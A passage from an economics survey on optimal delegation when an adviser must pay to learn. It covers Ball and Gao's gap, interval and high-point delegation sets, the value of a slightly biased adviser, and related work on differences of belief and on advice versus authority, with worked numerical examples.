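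The lump-sum result does not carry over to the uniform example if the politician may use gaps. Suppose that learning the state with certainty costs the adviser 1/12 and his bias is 0.1. Full discretion is just enough to persuade him to pay, and she loses 0.0100. If she instead caps the subsidy at 0.9 and bans subsidies between 0.547 and 0.653, his return from learning is the same and she loses only 0.0088. The gap does her very little harm here because he always learns the state and seldom wants a subsidy in that range.

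### One gap at most, and where it must lie

Ball and Gao prove that the best list can have a gap only around the guess the adviser favours when uninformed. Suppose it had a gap elsewhere, say from 0.2 to 0.3 when that guess is 0.6. Filling the gap would not change what he does when uninformed. It would let him follow the state more closely when informed, which helps them both in the uniform example, and it would give him more reason to learn. None of these effects would make her worse off.

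The same reasoning determines how wide the gap should be. Suppose his favourite guess is 0.6 and the list skips from 0.5 to 0.8. An ignorant adviser takes 0.5. He would still be willing to take it if she also permitted everything from 0.7 to 0.8, because 0.7 is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. Those extra options would only improve his informed choices. In general, she should forbid exactly the subsidies that an ignorant adviser would strictly prefer to the one she wants him to take, so that he is indifferent between the two edges of the gap.

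The one exception is when the upper edge of the gap is above the adviser's favourite subsidy even in the highest state (1 + β in the uniform example). He may then strictly prefer the lower edge, and adding options just below the upper edge can backfire because he would start using them in states where he had chosen the lower edge.

### The three forms

These rules leave only three possible shapes for the best list. Ball and Gao call them hollow, interval and high-point.

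| Form | Description | Example | Permitted subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow | A gap around his uninformed favourite, and a cap above it | β = 0.1, κ = 1/12 | 0.10 to 0.44, 0.76 to 0.95 |
| Interval | One range, with a cap between the two parties' uninformed favourites | β = 0.35, κ = 0.02 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| High-point | One range, and one isolated subsidy above both parties' favourites in every state | β = 0.3, research that almost never succeeds | 0.30 to 0.50, and 2.08 |

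*Examples of the three forms, all in the uniform example.*

In the hollow form, the part of the list above the gap can shrink to a single subsidy. In the interval form, the adviser's favourite guess is also off the list, because it is above the cap. An uninformed adviser then chooses the cap, which is somewhat above the politician's favourite. The politician accepts this because a slightly higher cap makes research more attractive to the adviser.

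In the high-point form, she also allows a subsidy of 2.08, which makes research a little more valuable to the adviser without affecting him if he stays ignorant. This looks perverse, since the right subsidy is never above 1 and even the adviser never wants more than 1.3. If he may choose only subsidies from 0.3 to 0.5, his return from learning is 0.00267. Adding 2.08 raises it to 0.00282, because when the state is above 0.99, about one time in a hundred, his favourite subsidy is slightly closer to 2.08 than to 0.5, so he chooses 2.08.

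Whether this small increase is worth anything depends on the cost of research. Suppose that his research has practically no chance of success unless his return is at least 0.0028, and one chance in ten thousand if it is. There are other ways to reach 0.0028, but they hurt the politician more:

- She could raise the cap from 0.5 to about 0.503. But his research nearly always fails, so he would nearly always choose this slightly worse subsidy.
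- She could add 1.1, which he likes exactly as much as 0.5 when he is ignorant. But an informed adviser would then choose 1.1 in every state above 1/2, and her loss when he is informed would be 0.099, more than the 0.083 she loses by deciding alone.

The isolated high point avoids both problems. When the research succeeds, her loss is 0.005 lower than if she had decided alone. The research succeeds once in ten thousand times, so her average gain is about 0.0000005. Ball and Gao's general construction also relies on research that seldom succeeds and on effort that jumps at a threshold. In the uniform example, it works for any bias above 0.29. For the exponential cost function, their numerical results suggest that the high-point form is never best over the range of biases and costs they examine. A description that covers every case has to include the high point, but the example gives little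 reason to look for it in practice.

An intermediate high point could not arise in Szalay's model. With an unbiased adviser, lowering the high point towards what both parties want would improve the informed decisions for both and encourage research, so the politician would always lower it. It could not arise in Semenov's model either, because the chance of learning is fixed and the high point affects her payoff only through his informed choices. Ball and Gao show that her payoff from these choices is never greatest at an intermediate high point, so she would either raise it until he never used it or lower it. In the example, a high point of 1.9 would be worse for her than 2.08, since he would choose 1.9 in a tenth of all states, and at 2.1 he would never choose the high point. She keeps it at an intermediate level only if a higher one would reduce his effort.

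### Which form is best

For an adviser with a small bias, the hollow form is best whatever research costs. Suppose a range ends at some subsidy y₀ below his uninformed favourite, and the politician adds the subsidy y₁ equally far above it. An uninformed adviser is still willing to choose y₀, but learning is now worth more to him because he has another useful option. If he learns the state, he switches to y₁ when it is above 1/2. The average state in those cases is 3/4, so the switch helps the politician on average, or at least does no harm, if 3/4 is at least 1/2 + β, the midpoint between y₀ and y₁. This holds when β is at most 1/4.

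For other distributions too, the hollow form is always best if the cap for an informed adviser is at least as high as the decision the adviser would favour without information. In the uniform example, the cap is 1 − β and the favoured decision is 1/2 + β, so this condition holds exactly when β is at most 1/4.

At the other extreme, a strongly biased adviser should have no ordinary options above his uninformed favourite. Even if the politician let him choose only up to 1/2 + β, her loss when he was informed would be

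β² − β/4 + 1/24.

This exceeds 1/12, her loss from deciding alone, when β is above (3 + √33)/24, or about 0.364. Putting a gap in the list or raising the cap would make his informed choices worse for her, so no amount of extra research could justify either change. Above this threshold, the best list is an interval or, with suitable costs, has a high point.

When the bias is between 1/4 and 0.364, the best limit depends on how strongly the agent's effort responds. Options above the gap now hurt the politician when the agent is informed, so they are worthwhile only if they induce enough extra research. Ball and Gao prove that the interval is best if the extra effort from each increase in Δ falls quickly enough. With the exponential cost function, this means that κ is below a level that depends on the bias, so research is easy.

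The interval can also be best when research is expensive. With a bias of 0.3, the uniform example gives:

- For κ = 0.005, the best list runs from 0.30 to 0.73. His research succeeds 99 per cent of the time without any higher options.
- For κ = 0.02, it runs from 0.30 to 0.73 and also includes 0.87. The extra option raises his chance of success to 95 per cent, from about 73 per cent.
- For κ = 0.25, it runs from 0.30 to 0.50. His research succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, and no acceptable list would raise this by much.

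Ball and Gao also trace how the best list changes with the bias when κ is 0.02.

| Bias β | Best list | Chance that research succeeds | Politician's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.50, 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.0035 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.54, 0.66 to 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60, 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.0316 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.66, 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.0461 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.73, 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.0647 |
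| 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.0828 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0833 |

*The uniform example with κ = 0.02. Deciding alone costs the politician 0.0833.*

As the bias grows, the upper range narrows, and at a bias of about 0.22 it becomes a single subsidy. That subsidy stays on the best list until the bias reaches about 0.34. Just below that bias, the adviser may choose any subsidy from 0.34 to 0.78, or a subsidy of 0.90, and his research succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Just above it, he may choose only from 0.34 to about 0.52, and his research succeeds 9 per cent of the time.

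The politician's loss does not jump, because the two lists are equally good for her at the switching point. With one, the adviser is well informed but his decisions are far too high. With the other, he is nearly ignorant and his decisions are close to her own best guess. Her loss at that point is about 0.082, barely less than the 0.083 from deciding alone. Two ministries with almost the same disagreement between politician and adviser could therefore have very different amounts of research, a great deal in one and almost none in the other, although the politicians do about equally well.

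Semenov's model has no such jump, because his agent's chance of learning is fixed. In the uniform example of his model, the best list is an interval when the bias is at least 1/4 and has a gap when the bias is smaller. The working paper says that the upper range becomes a single option once the bias reaches 1/6. But the conditions for the best gap and cap give 1/6 only if the agent is almost never informed. For example, if he is informed 95 per cent of the time and the bias is 0.2, the politician should still permit a narrow range above the gap, from 0.78 to 0.80.

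Semenov (2018) also shows that when the agent's chance of learning is fixed, the principal always benefits from a smaller constant bias. But Ball and Gao show that when the agent chooses his effort, the principal may do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

### A real chance of learning nothing

The argument that every biased adviser should face a gap depends on research being all-or-nothing. When research fails, the adviser falls back on a single guess, which the politician can forbid while barely restricting the adviser's informed choices.

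Ottaviani's signal removes that single guess, because it is always informative and spreads the adviser's best estimates evenly over a range around 1/2. A narrow gap around 1/2 + β then moves his choice up as often as down, so his average bias stays the same. The gap harms the politician exactly as it would if the adviser were unbiased. She loses the guaranteed gain of 2(1 − e)βδ and benefits only if the gap induces enough extra accuracy.

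The gain can survive even if research never fails completely, as long as the adviser's estimates bunch tightly around one value. The earlier density condition, applied to his estimates instead of the state, gives a rough test. With a bias of 0.1, a small gap just above the bunch helps if the density of estimates there halves within a distance of less than 0.07. Surveys that usually give either a clear answer or almost no information would meet this condition, but surveys that vary smoothly in how much they reveal might not. Ball and Gao acknowledge that their intuition for why bias can help relies on a positive chance of learning little, but they think the result would survive if the adviser never learned the state perfectly.

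The model does not cover a harder case, in which the adviser decides what to find out as well as how hard to look. In the model, a list affects his research only through one number, Δ, and the research either reveals the state exactly or leaves his beliefs unchanged. An adviser who could choose what to learn would tailor his research to the list. If he could choose only 0.25 or 0.75 and his bias were 0.1, he would want to know only whether the state was above 0.4. A gap might therefore make him learn more about which side of it to choose and less about everything else. The politician would have to predict, for every list she might offer, which beliefs he could end up with and how likely each was.

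Later work on flexible research gives the principal other tools. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), a mediator secretly chooses any experiment he likes, at a cost, and reveals information to a third party, who then acts. The principal influences the mediator with payments that can depend only on the third party's action. She therefore has one payment per action to influence his choice among all possible experiments, and he may prefer a different experiment from the one she wants. A delegation set would give her even less control, since she could only add or remove options.

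Other models vary what the agent learns about. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) studies research into several related characteristics and contrasts this with Ball and Gao's single unknown. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) allows flexible research in a choice among separate options, but the principal chooses which agent to hire instead of which decisions to permit. In *Delegation of Learning*, an expert divides his attention between sources over time. None of these papers determines which list of permitted decisions is best when the agent can choose what to learn.

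### Other distributions, menus and lotteries

The results extend well beyond the uniform example in other respects. Ball and Gao take their payoffs from Krähmer and Kováč (2016), whose *Optimal sequential delegation* lets the bias vary with the state and allows losses that are not squared. When the bias is constant, their main restriction is the earlier condition on the density. Ball and Gao need it in every state, not just where an informed adviser's cap leaves him free, because the politician may now raise the cap, or add a high point, to encourage research. If the density fell too steeply somewhere, an extra gap could be worthwhile for the same reasons as with an informed adviser, and the list might not take any of the three forms.

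In Krähmer and Kováč's model, the agent starts with a private hint about the state and learns the state exactly, at no cost, after accepting the principal's terms. She can offer him several lists of allowed decisions, and he first picks one list using only the hint. Krähmer and Kováč find that a single interval is best when the bias is small enough, and that when several lists do better, some of them have gaps. In Ball and Gao's model, a gap is best when the bias is small, because the agent may end up knowing nothing and the principal has to plan for his guess. Their agent has no private hint at the start, so she would learn nothing about him from his choice of list at that stage.

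Ball and Gao consider only fixed lists. Kováč and Mylovanov (2009) show that lotteries over decisions do not help the principal when the agent is informed, losses are squared and the density satisfies Ball and Gao's condition. Their proof does not cover an agent who must decide how much to learn. A lottery could in principle discourage ignorance in a different way from a gap, by attaching risk to the subsidies that an ignorant adviser favours.

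He and colleagues, McGovern and colleagues, and Augias and Uhe all allow random rules, but they do not settle this either, because their agents already know the state. In He and colleagues' model, the principal needs a gap in the rules even though she does not have to motivate research. A gap in a real organisation's rules is therefore not in itself evidence that the rules are meant to make people investigate.

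## When a slightly biased agent is better than an unbiased one

Ball and Gao prove that, under certain conditions on the cost of research, the politician does better with a slightly biased adviser than with one who agrees with her completely. In every table so far, by contrast, she loses more as the adviser's bias grows.

### Why punishing a biased adviser costs her less

A gap in the permitted subsidies pushes an unbiased adviser to do research, but whenever his research fails, the gap hurts the politician as much as it hurts him. With a biased adviser, she can forbid the subsidy he would choose without information and still allow subsidies close to the one she would choose.

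Ball and Gao's proof starts from the best list for an unbiased adviser, which has a gap of half-width δ around 1/2. The politician moves every subsidy on this list up by β and offers the result to an adviser with bias β. He makes the same choices as the unbiased adviser, only β higher, so his return from learning and his effort stay the same. Her loss changes in two ways:

- If his research fails, he was choosing δ below her favourite and now chooses only δ − β below it. Her loss falls by 2βδ − β².
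- If his research succeeds, his decisions used to be right on average and are now too high by β. Her loss rises by β².

Weighting these by their probabilities, her net gain is

β[2(1 − e)δ − β].

This is positive for any bias below 2(1 − e)δ. When research costs are κ = 0.05, for example, the best gap for an unbiased adviser runs from 0.38 to 0.62, and his research succeeds about 85 per cent of the time. Any bias below about 0.035 is better for her than none. If his bias is 0.02, she forbids subsidies between 0.40 and 0.64 instead, and her loss falls from 0.01515 to 0.01486. She could reduce it a little further by choosing a new list for him instead of moving the old one.

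The proof relies on squared losses, a constant bias and a distribution of states that is symmetric about its average. It also requires that the best list for an unbiased adviser has a gap, because moving a list without one would only lower her payoff by β². Ball and Gao therefore assume the earlier condition under which a narrow gap benefits her, c′(e)/c″(e) > 1 − e. In the uniform example, this means research costs below 1/12.

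That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Above 1/12, the politician would not use a gap with an unbiased adviser, but she can still gain by choosing a biased adviser and introducing a gap at the same time. If she sets a small δ and picks an adviser with β = (1 − e)δ, her loss in the uniform example changes by approximately

(1 − e)δ²(e − Δ/κ).

With the exponential cost function, e is always less than Δ/κ, so a slight bias reduces her loss however expensive research is. But the gain soon becomes negligible as the cost rises. At κ = 0.25, the best bias is about 0.036 and reduces her loss by less than 0.1 per cent.

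### How much the gain is worth

When the research cost is κ = 0.08, an unbiased adviser with full discretion succeeds with probability 0.65, and the politician loses 0.0294. The best gap to impose on him is only about 0.03 wide and hardly changes her loss. According to Ball and Gao, she does best at this cost with an adviser whose bias is about 0.036.

| Adviser's bias | Forbidden subsidies | Chance that research succeeds | Politician's loss |
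|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.0294 |
| 0 | 0.380 to 0.620 | 0.70 | 0.0300 |
| 0.036 | none | 0.65 | 0.0307 |
| 0.036 | 0.416 to 0.656 | 0.70 | 0.0287 |

*The uniform example with κ = 0.08.*

A gap of this width and the adviser's bias together lower her loss, though either alone would raise it. If the adviser's research fails, he chooses 0.416, which is 0.12 below his own favourite but only 0.084 below hers.

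Her loss falls by only 0.0007, or about 2 per cent. This is close to the best case, since Ball and Gao find that the gain is greatest at research costs between 0.07 and 0.08. They compare the gain to the harm she would suffer from a bias of 0.027 in an adviser who already knew the state. An unbiased adviser whose research cost 2 per cent less would serve her equally well. So when she chooses between candidates, she should care much more about how easily each can learn than about finding one with the ideal bias.

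In the uniform example, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045. Delegating to an informed adviser is worthwhile for biases up to 0.5, so Ball and Gao conclude that an adviser could be too closely aligned with the principal only if his bias is in the lowest 9 per cent of this range. At κ = 0.08, any bias up to about 0.066 is better than none, and a larger bias is worse than none.

### When the adviser disagrees about the facts

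So far, the adviser and the politician have agreed on how likely each state is but wanted different subsidies in each. An adviser might instead share the politician's aims but disagree about how likely each state is. Che and Kartik study such an adviser, who gathers evidence for a decision-maker, while the decision-maker still makes the decision. Each knows the other's beliefs, and neither changes their own merely because the other disagrees.

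Suppose the politician expects the right subsidy to be 0.5 and the adviser expects it to be 0.6, each with a variance of 0.04. If the adviser's research succeeds, both learn the right subsidy and the politician sets it. If it fails, she sets 0.5. The adviser believes this is too low by 0.1 on average, so he expects to lose the variance plus the square of 0.1, or 0.05. He therefore gains 0.05 from learning the right subsidy, while an adviser who shared her beliefs would gain only 0.04. He works harder because he expects the evidence to prove him right. Che and Kartik call this extra incentive the persuasion motive.

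A difference in aims has no such effect. An adviser who shares her beliefs but wants a subsidy 0.1 higher in every state loses 0.05 if the research fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. Success therefore reduces his loss by 0.04, the same as if he agreed with her about everything.

| Adviser | His loss if research fails | His loss if it succeeds | Return from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her about everything | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
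| Expects the state to be 0.1 higher | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wants a subsidy 0.1 higher in every state | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Expects 0.1 higher and wants 0.1 higher | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Expects 0.1 higher but wants 0.1 lower | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

*An adviser whose research, if it succeeds, reveals the state to the politician, who then decides.*

Che and Kartik call the adviser in the fourth row a zealot because he expects the evidence to favour the policy he already wants. The adviser in the last row is a skeptic. He suspects the evidence will lead the politician away from the policy he wants, so he has less reason to look for it than someone who agrees with her.

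In their main model, only the adviser sees the evidence, which does not fully settle the question. He cannot forge it, but he can hide it and say that his research failed. Suppose he and the decision-maker would both give new evidence a weight of 0.8 and their original estimates a weight of 0.2. After any finding, he still wants a subsidy 0.02 higher than she does. He therefore hides findings that would lead her to set a subsidy up to 0.04 lower than the one she sets when he reports nothing.

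The politician allows for this. If his research succeeds 70 per cent of the time, she sets 0.496 instead of 0.5 when he reports nothing. Her suspicion gives him another reason to find evidence he can show her. Che and Kartik call this motive avoiding prejudice. But he hides about 9 per cent of what he finds.

She still benefits from some difference of opinion. When the difference is small, the chance that he hides a finding is proportional to the difference, and the harm from each hidden finding is proportional to its square. The expected harm is therefore proportional to the cube of the difference, while his motive to persuade her grows with the square. She could avoid even this harm with an adviser whose aims offset the remaining disagreement. If he wanted subsidies 0.02 lower than she would with the same beliefs, he would have nothing to hide but would still want to persuade her.

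An adviser who differs from the decision maker only in his aims also works harder, to avoid the prejudice he faces when he presents no evidence. But when the difference is small, the extra effort helps her about as much as the hidden evidence hurts her. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, such an adviser is better than a like-minded one only if his bias is at least about twice the standard deviation of the state.

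Che and Kartik note that an adviser's aims alone can strongly motivate research when there are only two options. If an adviser badly wants a scheme that the politician is about to reject, research can't make the decision worse for him, since it will either leave the decision unchanged or reverse it. This is why the experts in Gerardi and Yariv's model should lean the opposite way from the principal. With a continuous decision, such as the size of a subsidy, the evidence could also move the politician even further from what the adviser wants.

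Full discretion removes both motives, because the adviser no longer has to persuade anyone or avoid suspicion. He does only as much research as a like-minded adviser would, then makes decisions that reflect his own beliefs. Che and Kartik conclude that a principal who grants full discretion should choose a like-minded adviser, but that she does even better by keeping the decision herself and choosing an adviser who disagrees with her.

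They do not consider delegation with limits, under which a difference of belief can also be useful. In the uniform example with κ = 0.08, suppose an adviser shares the politician's aims but thinks the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.12. She forbids subsidies between 0.50 and 0.74. If his research fails, he accepts 0.50, which is what she would choose. If it succeeds, he wants the same subsidy as she does. His research succeeds 70 per cent of the time, as with the best biased adviser, but her loss is 0.0257 instead of 0.0287. The difference of belief works better here because it disappears once he learns the state, whereas a difference in aims would persist.

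### Hiring someone less certain

In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser and the politician have different expectations of the state but are equally uncertain about it, so an adviser with full discretion gains no more from research than the politician would. Ilinov and colleagues study a choice between separate options, where a person's belief also determines how uncertain he is. They find that a principal who grants full discretion should hire someone whose beliefs differ from hers.

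In one example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, and the right choice is worth 1 to both the president and the minister. A minister who thinks one policy has a 0.7 chance of being right would pay at most 0.3 to find out for certain. An undecided minister, who thinks both policies equally likely to be right, would pay up to 0.5. If research can only reveal everything or nothing, the president can do no better than appoint an undecided minister.

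In the full model, the agent can design any investigation. He pays λ for each unit by which he expects it to reduce his uncertainty, measured by entropy. He concentrates on getting the decision right in the case he thinks more likely, so his beliefs affect both how much he learns and what he learns. An undecided agent learns the most but gives both cases equal attention, while a president who favours policy R mostly cares about choosing correctly when R is right.

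The best compromise is an agent who leans her way but less strongly. If μ is the probability she gives to R being the right policy, she should choose an agent who gives it the probability

√μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ)).

When μ is 0.7, this is 0.604.

| Probability the agent gives to R | Chance he is right if R is right | Chance he is right if L is right | Chance he is right, by her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
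| 0.70 (same as hers) | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.731 |
| 0.604 (best) | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.767 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.731 |

*Ilinov and colleagues' model when the principal gives R a probability of 0.7 and λ is 1. Without an agent she would choose R and expect to be right with probability 0.7.*

Appointing the best agent instead of a like-minded one more than doubles the value of delegating, from 0.031 to 0.067. This effect is far larger than in the uniform example. The formula for the best agent does not depend on λ, but the amount of research does. When λ is 1, a like-minded agent does no research if the president gives R a probability above 0.73, while the best agent still does some up to 0.88. Above 0.88, an undecided agent would still do research, but his choices would differ too much from what she thinks best.

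When there are more than two options, the best agent again ranks them in the same order as the principal but sees smaller differences between them. He therefore seriously considers at least as many options as a like-minded agent would.

Ilinov and colleagues also compare choosing an agent by his beliefs with other ways of influencing him. An agent who shares the principal's beliefs would behave like one chosen for his beliefs if he suitably preferred one option, or if she paid him for choosing it. She cannot do better by combining these methods, and payments cost her money. When an agent's beliefs are already close to the best ones, she would not gain by paying him a bonus for being right.

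Forbidding options does not help her at all in this model, which seems to contradict the case for a gap. The results differ because the payoffs do. A gap in the heat-pump subsidy removes middling choices that are never very wrong. In Ilinov and colleagues' model, an option is either right or wrong, so the agent's safest choice is the option most likely to be right, and she would not want to forbid it. They add that beliefs and tastes are no longer interchangeable if the agent's payoffs allow for degrees of correctness. Choosing an agent by his tastes can then be strictly better.

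### Advisers who trust their evidence too much

People can also disagree about how much the evidence proves. In an extension of their model, Che and Kartik find that an adviser who overrates the accuracy of his evidence works harder to obtain it. If advisers differ only in this respect, a decision-maker who makes the decision herself should choose one who considers his evidence conclusive.

Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, finds that an agent's overconfidence can benefit the principal even when he receives his information for free. The principal delegates the decision and can choose an agent by how he interprets his private signal. All candidates agree with her about how likely each state and each signal is. With squared losses, her choice of agent cannot change the average bias in his decisions, but it can spread that bias more evenly across signals. A well-calibrated agent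 is best only if the expected disagreement between her and the agent is the same after every signal.

One of Espitia's examples has two equally likely states, 0 and 10, and a signal that is right four times out of five. The principal wants the decision to match the state θ, but the agent prefers 3 + θ/3, so he responds too little to the state. If she decides alone, she loses 25 on average. A well-calibrated agent chooses 3.7 after the low signal and 5.7 after the high one, and she loses 20.1. An agent who treats the signal as certain chooses 3 and 6.3, and her loss falls to 17.9 because his overconfidence partly makes up for his weak response.

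If the agent responds too much to what he learns, the principal is better off with an underconfident agent. But an agent who hardly trusts his information adds little to what she already knows, and unless his bias averages zero, she does better deciding alone. In the uniform example, the adviser's bias is the same in every state, so Espitia's argument gives the politician no reason to want an overconfident adviser. The model does not cover the extra research that overconfidence might encourage, because the agent's information is fixed.

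### Paying to change the bias

Instead of searching for a suitable adviser, the politician could try to change the one she has. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, studies a principal who pays for the information herself. After seeing what it reveals, she can also pay to bring the agent's tastes nearer to her own through training or closer oversight. Because the agent chooses between two actions, she either leaves him alone or pays for the smallest change that alters his choice.

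Suppose the politician gains 1 if the heat-pump scheme succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and each is equally likely. She would launch it whenever success is more likely than failure, but the adviser would launch it only if the probability of success is at least 0.8. A survey that moves the probability to 0.7 or 0.3 is useless to her unless she also trains him, because he would never launch. With training, the survey is worth 0.2 to her before she pays for either. A survey that moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.1 is worth 0.4, and training adds nothing because he already acts as she wishes.

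Training can thus make a survey more valuable, but it can also become unnecessary if the survey is better. Ozbek shows that cheaper training may lead the principal to buy either more or less information. The agent does no research in this model, so bias cannot motivate him to do any. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into research, which gives the politician a reason to leave some of his bias in place.

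### If she does not know his bias

All these results assume that the principal knows how the agent differs from her. Espitia defends the assumption with evidence that employers quickly learn about their employees' characteristics. Ilinov and colleagues concede that experts may present their views strategically. Ball and Gao's result is sensitive to mistakes about the bias.

In the example with κ = 0.08, the politician places the gap so that an adviser with a bias of 0.036 is indifferent between its edges and takes the lower one, 0.416. If his bias is 0.04 instead, he slightly prefers the upper edge and chooses 0.656 whenever his research fails, which raises her loss from 0.0287 to 0.0345. She could guard against this by starting the upper range at 0.684, so that he takes the lower edge at any bias below 0.05. But if his bias is 0.036, the wider gap reduces her advantage over having an unbiased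 adviser from 0.0007 to 0.0002. If he has no bias, the original list gives her a loss of 0.0304, which is worse than giving him full discretion.

Mistaking the direction of the bias also increases her loss. If the adviser wants subsidies 0.036 lower than she does, the same list gives her a loss of 0.0330. With this list, she should prefer a biased adviser to an unbiased one only if she is at least about 85 per cent sure of the direction.

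If she has no idea which way he leans, she can still limit the harm. Suppose she knows that the size of his bias is 0.036 and forbids all subsidies between 0.428 and 0.572 except 0.5. Whichever way he leans, an adviser whose research has failed is then willing to choose 0.5, and he has slightly more reason to do research than under full discretion. Her loss is 0.0298, compared with 0.0307 under full discretion and 0.0294 with an unbiased adviser.

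## Advice or authority when the expert must pay to learn

Dessein's result that full discretion is better than advice assumes that the adviser knows the exact state and cannot credibly pass it on. An adviser who has to pay for each piece of evidence usually stops after a few findings, which are easier to report honestly than an exact figure. Having to convince the politician can also make him work harder, as in Che and Kartik's model, where he can show her his evidence. This can also happen when he cannot prove what he found, though for different reasons.

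### Evidence that comes one interview at a time

Argenziano and colleagues make evidence costly in the uniform example. Suppose the right subsidy, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share θ of households that could not afford a heat pump without help. The adviser can interview randomly chosen households at a cost of c each, and each one needs help with probability θ. He chooses the number of interviews, n, at the start.

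If k of the n households need help, the best estimate of the state is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no interviews this is 1/2. After one interview it is 1/3 or 2/3, and after two it is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Every value of k from 0 to n is equally likely beforehand, and the average squared error that remains is

1/(6(n + 2)).

The first interview therefore lowers the error from 1/12 to 1/18, a gain of 1/36. The second gains 1/72 and the third 1/120.

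An adviser with full discretion sets the subsidy at his estimate plus β. As before, his bias does not change how much he wants to learn, so he keeps interviewing until the next interview would reduce the error by less than c. A politician who did the interviews herself would stop after the same number, n*. For example, n* is 2 when c is 0.009. Delegating saves her the price of the interviews, cn*, but the adviser's bias gives her a loss of β². Full discretion is therefore better for her than doing everything herself when β² is less than cn*.

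### Why a little evidence is easy to report

Now let the politician keep the decision and ask the adviser how many households needed help. If she believes him, she sets the subsidy at the estimate that follows from his answer. Neighbouring estimates are 1/(n + 2) apart, so the smallest possible exaggeration raises the subsidy by that much. He wants it only β higher. The lie therefore pays only if β is more than half the step, and he reports honestly as long as

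β ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

With a bias of 0.1, he can report up to three interviews in full. After more than three, the estimates are so close together that he would distort his answer slightly, so he can only say roughly how many households needed help. As the number of interviews grows, his messages approach the widening intervals that Crawford and Sobel found.

An honest report gives the politician all of the adviser's information without his bias. If he does n* interviews under either arrangement and can report them in full, she loses β² less by taking his advice than by giving him full discretion, which is enough to reverse Dessein's ranking.

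Knowing less can even make him a better adviser. With a bias of 0.1, an adviser who knows the state exactly can send two messages, and the politician's loss is 0.0308. An adviser who has done eight interviews can send three messages, reporting that no households, one to three, or more than three are in need, and her loss is 0.0300. But if she gave him full discretion after the same eight interviews, her loss would be only 0.0267. Advice does better than discretion when the adviser's evidence is coarse, but it loses this advantage as he gathers more.

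Argenziano and colleagues turn this into a condition on the price of evidence. If the politician can see how many interviews the adviser does, advice is better for her than full discretion whenever

β ≤ 1/(1 + √(1 + 2/(3c))).

If the decision-maker cannot see how many interviews the expert does, he can also cheat by doing fewer and then giving the answer that suits his bias. The proven condition for hidden effort allows only half as large a bias as the one for visible effort.

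| Price of an interview c | Interviews under full discretion | Largest bias, effort visible | Largest bias, effort hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| 0.009 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.052 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| 0.0001 | 39 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

*The bias up to which Argenziano and colleagues' conditions ensure that advice beats full discretion.*

Under the same conditions, she also does better taking advice than doing the interviews herself, because she gets the same evidence or better and he pays for it. The one exception is when interviews are so expensive that she would have done none, in which case she may do only as well with advice as she would alone.

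These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so advice can still be the better choice at a somewhat larger bias. They apply only to Pareto-efficient equilibria, meaning those where no other equilibrium would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

### Making him buy more than he would for himself

So far the adviser has done n* interviews under either arrangement. The politician would like more because the adviser pays for them, and if she keeps the decision, she has two ways to get them.

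If she can see his effort, she can refuse to listen unless he has done enough. Suppose she expects n interviews and will otherwise ignore him and set the subsidy at 1/2. His best alternative is then to do none, which leaves him with an error of 1/12. He complies if

1/(6(n + 2)) + cn ≤ 1/12, or n ≤ 1/(12c) − 2.

At a price of 0.009, the expert would do up to seven interviews, compared with two under full discretion. With a bias of 0.05, he could report all seven honestly.

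This threat is possible in theory because babbling is always an equilibrium, but it would be awkward to carry out. If the adviser arrived with two interviews and an honest report, both of them would gain if she listened. A rule can make the threat more believable. Argenziano and colleagues cite the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which allow an expert to testify only if the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A judge who finds that an expert falls short of this standard typically disqualifies him instead of hearing a limited version of his testimony.

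When the politician cannot see the adviser's effort, she cannot react to it. But she still interprets what he says on the assumption that he has done the expected number of interviews. The subsidies he can get from her therefore suit only that amount of evidence.

In Argenziano and colleagues' first example, an interview costs 1/35 but the first one is worth only 1/36, so an adviser with full discretion does none, and the politician loses 1/12 + β². Acting alone, she would also do none and would lose 1/12. Suppose instead that she keeps the decision and both expect him to do one interview. She sets 2/3 if he says that the household needed help and 1/3 if he says that it did not. If he does the interview and reports honestly, her loss is 1/18, a third less than she would lose alone.

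If he skips the interview, he cannot get 1/2 + β, the decision he would prefer without information. He has to claim one of the two results, and he claims that the household needed help, because 2/3 is closer to what he wants. His expected loss is then 1/12 + (1/6 − β)², compared with 1/18 + β² + 1/35 if he does the interview. The interview is better for him if β is at most 17/210, or about 0.081. With a bias of 0.05, the interview is worth 0.039 to him when he must advise and only 0.028 when he decides. A larger bias weakens the effect, since it brings 2/3 closer to the decision he would prefer without information.

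As with Szalay's gap, no subsidy between 1/3 and 2/3 is available, but here the politician has not committed herself in advance. She sets 1/3 or 2/3 because that is her best choice given what she believes.

The second example shows that the effect does not depend on removing the middle decision. An interview costs between 1/72 and 1/48, and the adviser's bias is at most 1/24. The politician would do one interview herself, but the adviser does two. Depending on his report, she chooses 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If he did only one interview, his estimate would be 1/3 or 2/3, but he would have to settle for a decision of 1/4 or 3/4. This gap raises the value of the second interview to him from 1/72 to 1/48.

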